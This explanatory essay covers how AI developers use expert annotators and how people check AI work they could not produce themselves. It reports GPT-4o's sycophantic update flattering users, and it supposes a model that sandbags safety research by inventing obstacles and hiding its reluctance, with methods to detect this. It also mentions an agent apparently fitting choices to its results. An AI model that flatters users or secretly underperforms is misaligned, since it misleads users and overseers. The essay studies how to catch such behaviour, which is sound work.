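Stumpers also become less reliable as they become rarer. Suppose a linguist tries 200 questions on a model that gets 190 right. The linguist recognises all ten failures but also wrongly faults ten of the right answers. Half of the 20 stumpers are then the linguist's mistakes, and their rubrics penalise right answers. Reviewers will catch some of these mistakes, but a reviewer with the same training may miss them. Before accepting a stumper, a developer could ask a second expert to answer the question without seeing the first expert's answer.

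Other annotators build simulated workplaces. Mercor gives a team of consultants, lawyers or teachers email accounts and calendars, then has them act out a project, such as a mining company deciding whether to enter the data-centre business. The team produces a hundred or more documents. A second team uses these to set tasks that a model working in the imaginary company will fail, and writes the rubrics and ideal answers. One worker described spending several 16-hour days producing documents. Another project was called Management Consulting World No. 133, so there may be many of these simulated workplaces.

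The software in these workplaces can also be a copy. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* mentions that Anthropic and OpenAI are teaching models to use programs such as Salesforce, for customer records, and Zendesk, for customer support. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) reports that in 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in.

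Practice software can automate part of a judgment. If the task is to refund a customer, a program can check the database afterwards to confirm that the right person received the right amount and nothing else changed. The program can't determine whether the customer deserved a refund. Someone who has done the job has to decide that, but only once, when setting the task, and the model can then attempt the task thousands of times.

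Models are also taking over some of this work. DeepSeek reported training V3.2 on more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for agents, and models generated many of them. Professionals are therefore probably most useful for what a model can't work out from public text. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, similarly says that an agent has to know how a particular company does a task, under its own systems and policies. He has an interest in saying so, but a model probably can't know a company's unwritten rules unless someone tells it.

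### OpenAI's physicians

OpenAI has published more about its work with doctors than about most of its other annotation. Its network has more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, who together cover 49 languages and 26 medical specialties. By June 2026 they had reviewed more than 700,000 model responses. They assess whether an answer is accurate, clear, complete and suitably cautious. They also identify what went wrong and describe what an ideal answer would do. OpenAI then turns their comments into rubrics.

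That is about 2,700 responses for each physician. If each review took ten minutes, the average doctor would have spent 450 hours on it, or about eleven weeks of full-time work. At $150 an hour, the total would be about $17.5 million. These are rough estimates because OpenAI has not published the review time or the pay, but they suggest a programme that is large by medical standards and a small expense for a company of OpenAI's size.

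Even so, the network has few or no doctors for some combinations of specialty and language. There are 26 specialties and 49 languages, which make 1,274 combinations. If each of 260 physicians had one specialty and worked in two languages, they could cover at most 520. An answer in a less common language about a rare eye disease may therefore never reach a doctor who knows both. This matters because one of the failures OpenAI asks about is ignoring what care is available locally.

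People also can't review more than a tiny part of what the model writes. OpenAI counts billions of messages about health every week. If the number is two billion, everything the physicians have ever reviewed amounts to less than four minutes of messages. For the rest, OpenAI uses automatic monitors that look for possible factual errors. It reported that the share of health responses with at least one flagged issue had fallen by 71% in two months.

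OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so a fall of 71% could mean a drop from 10% to 2.9% or from 0.1% to 0.03%. The monitors count only the errors they can detect, so the measured rate will fall if the new model makes fewer of those, even if it makes more errors of other kinds. Doctors could test for this by reviewing a random sample of answers that the monitors had passed.

The largest gap in OpenAI's account is how the rubrics affect the model. OpenAI writes that the rubrics help its researchers measure responses and that physicians' feedback informs how ChatGPT answers, but it doesn't say that the rubrics supply rewards during training. They easily could, since Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on OpenAI's published rubrics. OpenAI has probably tried this too, but it may instead use the rubrics to find weaknesses and then correct them with other data.

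In either case, the physicians mostly judge and explain. This role fits the evidence that their own answers are no longer better than the model's, but it depends on their ability to recognise the model's mistakes. OpenAI did not report testing physicians on answers with known errors, which would have measured how many they miss.

### Who does the work, and for how much

Specialists can now earn far more than general annotators. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from late 2025, lists contract work at Mercor from $20 to $185 an hour, for jobs such as medical secretary, film director and private detective. A rival, Surge AI, offered up to $1,000 an hour for the expertise of start-up chief executives and venture capital partners. Mercor has paid poets $150 an hour, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future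 of Knowledge Work*. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) mentions reports that OpenAI was working with Juilliard music students and former investment bankers.

Nieman Lab interviewed a woman who earned about $17 to $20 an hour on most projects for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. She used a rubric to rate real chatbot conversations, usually in half-hour blocks. The answers she rated varied widely, including cover letters and responses about mathematics or health.

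| Work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Tagging Instagram videos | $21, later $16 |
| Rating chatbot conversations | $17 to $20 |
| Copywriting, as advertised | from $45 |
| Poetry | $150 |
| Advice from start-up chief executives | up to $1,000 |

The advertised rates are a poor guide to what people earn. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors. That averages about $133 each per day, or less than three hours' work at $50 an hour. Bloomberg put the total at $1.5 million a day nine months earlier.

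Investors expect more growth. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation the year before. Foody announced the deal and named the chip company NVIDIA among the investors. The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor* reports that NVIDIA is also a customer and uses Mercor's data to develop its open models, so demand for annotators' work isn't limited to companies that keep their models private.

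Foody writes that more than five million experts in Mercor's network are "getting paid to train frontier AI models". If 30,000 work on a given day, that is about one in 170 of the network. The rest may have worked in the past or only signed up. A long waiting list helps the company keep pay down.

Foody also writes that Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employees' salaries. Those salaries don't include pay for the contractors who produce its data, which comes to almost $1.5 billion a year at $4 million a day. If Mercor had 500 employees with an average salary of $200,000, its inference would cost $300 million a year, about a fifth of the contractors' pay. Foody doesn't say how much of the inference is for checking contractors' work, interviewing applicants or writing software.

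Working conditions matter to developers as well as workers because they affect the data. Nearly everyone from Mercor whom Dzieza interviewed said that pay and time limits shrank as projects went on. One project for Meta, with about 5,000 people, closed in November 2025 and reopened as a new project with the same work at $16 an hour instead of $21. Some workers began turning off the timing software and working unpaid because they feared losing their place. A customer that relies on the recorded hours would then greatly underestimate how long a careful rubric takes and set the next time limit too low.

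Some of this pressure comes from the developers. According to Dzieza, a developer that finds its model weak at chemistry orders a batch of chemistry data, checks how the data affects the model, then orders something slightly different or stops. This is a sensible way to run experiments, but it makes the work start and stop without warning, and an annotator who may lose the job next week has less reason to learn it well. Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that the work is project-based and can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job.

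### What happened to generalists

In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI, the developer of Grok, had laid off about 500 people, roughly a third of its annotation team. Most were generalists, who labelled and rated many kinds of material. xAI told staff it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. The same month, Wired reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, had laid off more than 200 people who rated Google's AI products. According to Wired, internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train a system that could rate answers automatically.

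Thousands of generalists still do this work. According to an internal document cited by Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, projects for OpenAI can include more than ten thousand contractors. Hundreds of them work on Project Lily, which Cox described from leaked instructions in September 2026. A contractor reads a real user's conversation with ChatGPT, summarises what the user wants, then rates and critiques several possible answers. According to the instructions, answers should be accurate and "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

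The contractors also mark answers down for flattering the user or for making ChatGPT sound like a person. Generalists are better suited to this than to checking medical doses, because an ordinary reader can tell when an answer is gushing, and someone reading a stranger's conversation has less reason to enjoy the flattery than the user did. Summarising the request first should also help, because the contractor has to notice what the user asked before a polished answer distracts them.

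But the conversations cover more than tone. The woman who worked for Outlier had to judge answers about health. Google's raters have had as little as ten minutes for a task, according to a Guardian report quoted in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment also had ten minutes, and they accepted many wrong programs. A developer that wants generalists to rate warmth could ask them only about warmth and send the factual claims to someone with the time and knowledge to check them.

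The sources don't show how many generalists lost their jobs because models had replaced them. xAI said it cut generalists because it preferred specialists, and developers may also be moving work between suppliers. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta as a customer after a data breach, which would have affected the people on the project in much the same way as being replaced by models.

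### Annotators who use models

Companies that sell human data generally forbid annotators to use AI, but some annotators use it anyway. A contractor for OpenAI told Cox that people use it "all the time" and that doing so is the quickest way to get fired. Another shared a termination letter that questioned the authenticity of their work. Mercor told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) reports that a Mercor spokeswoman had earlier acknowledged that the company had caught some workers using AI to critique AI.

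Time pressure is one reason annotators use chatbots for their work. Dzieza interviewed a retail expert who had to invent tasks that a model would fail. Her target time fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write a prompt that they couldn't answer. Then she asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded like AI and, if so, to make it sound more human.

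Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often specialist annotators use language models to do their work. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired 44 crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of the summaries involved a language model. The sample was small, and workers had an unusually strong temptation to use a model because it could do the task in seconds. But models have since become much better at nearly every annotation task, so the same temptation now applies to more kinds of work.

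Catching annotators who use AI is difficult. OpenAI's reviewers are not allowed to use AI detectors, which are described as unreliable in their instructions, or the writing aid Grammarly. They look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work, and must not tell annotators what made them suspicious. If 1,000 of 10,000 contractors used AI, and reviewers correctly suspected 60% of them but also 5% of the others, they would suspect 1,050 people, 450 of whom had not used AI. AI use is even harder to detect in rankings than in essays, because choosing an answer leaves no writing to examine.

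A label that an annotator copied from a model may well be correct, but it isn't the independent judgment the developer paid for. Suppose annotators judge claims as true or false, each is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree on 62.5% of claims. Now suppose 40% of them secretly copy the same model, which is right 85% of the time. Average accuracy rises to 79% and agreement to 71%, so the data looks better. But the developer could have bought the model's answers for almost nothing, and the model's mistakes are now recorded as human judgments.

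Annotators' secret use of AI does the most harm where human labels are most useful. Xu and colleagues improved their reward model by sending people the comparisons on which the AI labels were doubtful. If annotators pass those comparisons back to a similar model, the developer pays for a human opinion on questions the model couldn't settle and gets another AI label instead. Secret use could also affect comparisons between people and models. If some of the physicians who wrote answers for OpenAI's test had ignored the rule against AI, the true gap between unaided doctors and the model would probably be larger than the published one.

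Another contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. If 2% of annotators always picked the worst answer on comparisons that the rest get right 80% of the time, overall accuracy would fall only to about 78%. A few saboteurs are a smaller problem than many honest annotators who copy the same model, because the saboteurs' mistakes are few and don't all favour one kind of answer.

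Banning AI altogether also has drawbacks. Liu and colleagues got their best reward model when annotators could use search engines and AI models. OpenAI's rules deny annotators much of that help, and if annotators break the rules, nobody can inspect the help they get. A developer could instead provide the tools itself, record what each annotator saw before deciding, and have a separate group work without AI on screens the developer controls. It would then know which labels are independent of its models, and could use the separate group only where it needs such labels.

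## Cases where people checked work they could not have produced

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it far too eager to please. It flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. Few companies have described so openly which checks they ran before a release and what they did with the results.

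User ratings were part of the cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. People can give a ChatGPT answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, and OpenAI uses these ratings in training. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on such short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* adds that the update included a new reward based on these ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

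Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests against the old model, the small number of users who tried the new one seemed to like it. None of the expert testers who talked to the model explicitly flagged sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but some also said that the model "felt" slightly off. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

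OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and a vague impression, and it went with the numbers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought this choice was the biggest mistake of the episode.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching flattery. OpenAI had trained the model partly to give answers that users like, then tested whether users liked them, so the result would have been good whether the model had become more helpful or more flattering. The testers' impression was much less precise, but it didn't depend on how much ordinary users enjoyed the answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* proposed, as one remedy, having more users try models before release. That would help if OpenAI asked them about something other than whether they liked the answers, but otherwise it would only measure the same approval more precisely.

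OpenAI deserves some leniency here, because testers probably feel that something is off about many harmless updates, and a company that withheld all of them would release very little. A developer would need a record of earlier misgivings and how they turned out to know how much weight such a feeling deserves. But OpenAI could still have treated the feeling as a reason to investigate. In an afternoon, a tester could have given the model 20 business plans, five of them hopeless. Warm replies to all five would be hard to excuse, even though a single one could pass for encouragement.

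### Proofs that almost nobody had understood

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and reported solving special cases of another 27%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Mathematicians can easily spend months checking one difficult proof.

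The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), that people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found much of the paper unclear and complained that it kept mentioning earlier work without explaining its use.

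That proof came with code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A reader who can't follow the argument can still learn that the theorem is true, as long as they understand the statement of the theorem.

About 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about using Lean for mathematics. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers that had no Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error, such as a plus instead of a minus, invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

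The papers with Lean code are probably more reliable than those without it, but the withdrawals are hardly evidence of that. All three came from a single mistake, and a mistake that landed in a paper at random would have had a 55% chance of landing in one without code. The good reason to trust the checked proofs is that Lean has checked every step. Serious errors may also be more common than the three withdrawals out of 722 papers (0.4%) suggest, because readers had had only one day to look.

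### What a proof checker leaves to people

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Xena's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A natural two-line version in Lean is wrong because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This particular slip would do little damage, because it makes the statement false and Lean would reject any proof of it. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If somebody required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would be true only because it covered no cases, and Lean would accept a very short proof. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice either mistake on reading the statement.

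The statement is much harder to read when it depends on long definitions. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, scattered through more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the exceptions on the list.

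The post argues that the best evidence that those definitions are correct is that Lean accepted the proof. This argument is reasonable when the theorem lists every possibility. If one group on the list had the wrong definition, the real group would probably be missing, so the theorem would be false and Lean would have rejected any proof of it. The argument is weaker for theorems that a wrong definition could make easier to prove.

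People also have to check that the code proves the main result of the paper it comes with. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw it beside the paper could easily assume that it did.

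Finally, somebody has to run the code, which isn't always easy. Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked the post's author to look at it. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the author declined to vouch for anything until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The checker can also have faults. In August 2026, Lean's lead developer published an account of a soundness bug, which can let a checker accept a proof of something false.

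By mid-November nobody had systematically run these tests on OpenAI's collection, though Xena had no reason to expect any paper to fail. Most of the tests are far easier than reading the proofs. A specialist may need only a few minutes to read a short formal statement whose proof would take months to follow. But few annotators have the training to read such statements, and a correct proof may still be as hard to learn from as the one Moshkovitz tried to read.

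### Rewriting a proof as a way to check it

If a company wants to join 50 towns by cable and knows what each possible cable would cost, the minimum spanning tree is the set of 49 cables that connects every town for the least money. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) gives a method that finds the minimum spanning tree of a network in time proportional to the network's size, without making any random choices.

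This problem had been open for decades, as Aaronson explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), and Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it. The authors say that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated all the main ideas, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". Their part was to verify the argument carefully, then simplify and clarify it.

Experiments could have confirmed only part of the result. People could run the new method on thousands of networks and compare its trees with those of an older method, but they couldn't confirm the improvement in speed by timing it. The best earlier method without random choices was slower only by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which grows so slowly that it doesn't exceed 4 for any network anyone could build. Differences in how the two programs were written could easily affect the timings more than that. The claim is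 about networks of every size, so it needs a proof that somebody has to check.

The statement that Aaronson quotes doesn't mention a proof checker, so a reader with only that statement would have to trust the spanning tree paper's three authors or go through the proof. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a related problem whose authors also had help from Astra models, comes with Lean files for its shortest-path results, so readers can run the check themselves.

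Simplifying a proof is a more demanding check than reading it. A tired reader can let a doubtful step pass because the next one looks familiar. Someone who replaces ten steps with four has to know what the ten were for, and if one of them was wrong, the replacement will often fail too. The simplified proof is also easier for other specialists to check. Khanna and colleagues had more reason to be careful than most annotators because their names are on the paper.

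The quoted statement doesn't include the number of mistakes the authors found in Astra's argument. Their checking was clearly valuable if they corrected several, but if they found none, the argument may have been right from the start or they may have missed something. Nobody can estimate from one successful paper how often specialists would miss an error in work of this kind.

### Finished research that experts rejected

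Much research doesn't produce a theorem or a program that a computer can test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables starts receiving a different kind of data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference, and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

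An automatic check would have missed most of what was wrong. The agents had fixed their own technical problems, run hundreds of experiments and supplied code that reproduced their results. The reviewers objected to the choice of experiments and to the conclusions. In the project on tables, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the other, found its methods bizarre, and it seemed to him that the agent had made some of its choices after seeing the results.

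AI reviewers had already raised many of the same objections. Each agent could send its drafts to a separate model that saw only the paper, and this reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. One of its objections was that other statistics could still work even though six hand-designed ones had failed. But it listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

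The experts' main contribution was therefore to recognise which objections were fatal. CriticGPT's contractors did a simpler version of this job when they deleted its trivial criticisms. Judging objections seems a good use of an expert's time, because a model can easily list many possible faults, and someone who has worked on the question for months can often tell which ones would ruin the paper.

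However, the experts knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't find out whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good paper, because there were only two papers and both were bad.

A more basic limit is that the agents' work was worse than the reviewers' own. Nguyen and Africa had helped write better papers on the same questions, so they could compare the agents' work with those. If the agents had understood the questions better than the reviewers did, an unfamiliar choice of experiment might have been a mistake or an improvement, and the reviewers would have had more trouble telling which.

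### A fault that no single answer reveals

Some faults are hard to see in any one answer. Suppose a model puts less effort into safety research than into other work without admitting it, abandoning solutions that work and inventing obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completes 10% of the graded items when the developer presents the work as safety research and 20% when it's presented as capabilities research.

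An annotator who marked these items one at a time could get every verdict right and never notice that the model fails more often when the task is described as being about safety. The model fails 90% of items under that description and 80% under the other, so a failure is only about 1.13 times as likely when the task is about safety. Anyone who saw a single failure would sensibly conclude that the task was hard. If the items were independent, a researcher would need about 200 under each description for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

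People can learn more from reading how a model worked than from grading what it produced. Someone who sees a model drop a solution that was passing its tests has reason to be suspicious, and more reason after seeing it happen three times. Staff who use a model on their own projects are also more likely than an annotator to know when an obstacle it describes doesn't exist.

Developers could give annotators some of the same advantages. They could show one person 20 answers by the same model to related requests, along with its working, instead of sending the answers to 20 people, and ask what the answers have in common. They could also change one detail of a request, such as its stated purpose, and ask the annotator whether the model's effort changed. This would also have suited GPT-4o, whose flattery was much easier to recognise across many conversations than in one.

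People also often see patterns that aren't there. If 40 annotators each look for something odd in 20 answers, a few will think they've found something just by chance. Developers should treat the annotators' suspicions as ideas to test on new answers. A good test is to compare answers on tasks that differ only in their stated purpose.

The model in the example might be holding back because its training taught it to avoid some of the tasks, such as helping other models evade monitors. In that case, refusing openly could be reasonable, and hiding the reluctance would be worse than the reluctance itself. If annotators score only completed work, a model that refuses openly and one that pretends to be stuck both get zero. Annotators could separately mark whether the model honestly reported what it had done.

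### Errors that leave no case

These episodes are public because somebody noticed something. If nobody had opened the paper with the sign error, OpenAI would not have withdrawn anything. Cases like these can show that a kind of check sometimes works, but not how often, because most of its failures are missing from the record.

The missing cases also probably differ from the known ones. GPT-4o's flattery had an audience of hundreds of millions, many of whom could recognise it. A wrong claim about a rare drug interaction might reach 50 people in private conversations, and those it harmed might never connect the harm with the answer.

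If two people check the same work separately, their results can be used to estimate how many errors are still undiscovered. Suppose the first finds 20 errors in a set of proofs, the second finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's errors, so the second person seems to catch about half of all errors. That would put the total at about 30. Together the two have found 25, which leaves about five. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and seeing how many of the next catch have marks.

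The estimate is too low when both people tend to miss the same errors. Suppose the proofs contain another 30 errors that neither person has the knowledge to recognise. The two lists would be the same, so the estimate would still be five remaining errors when there were 35. A third reviewer with the same training would miss them too, but writing the proofs in Lean could expose them, because each faulty step would fail to compile.
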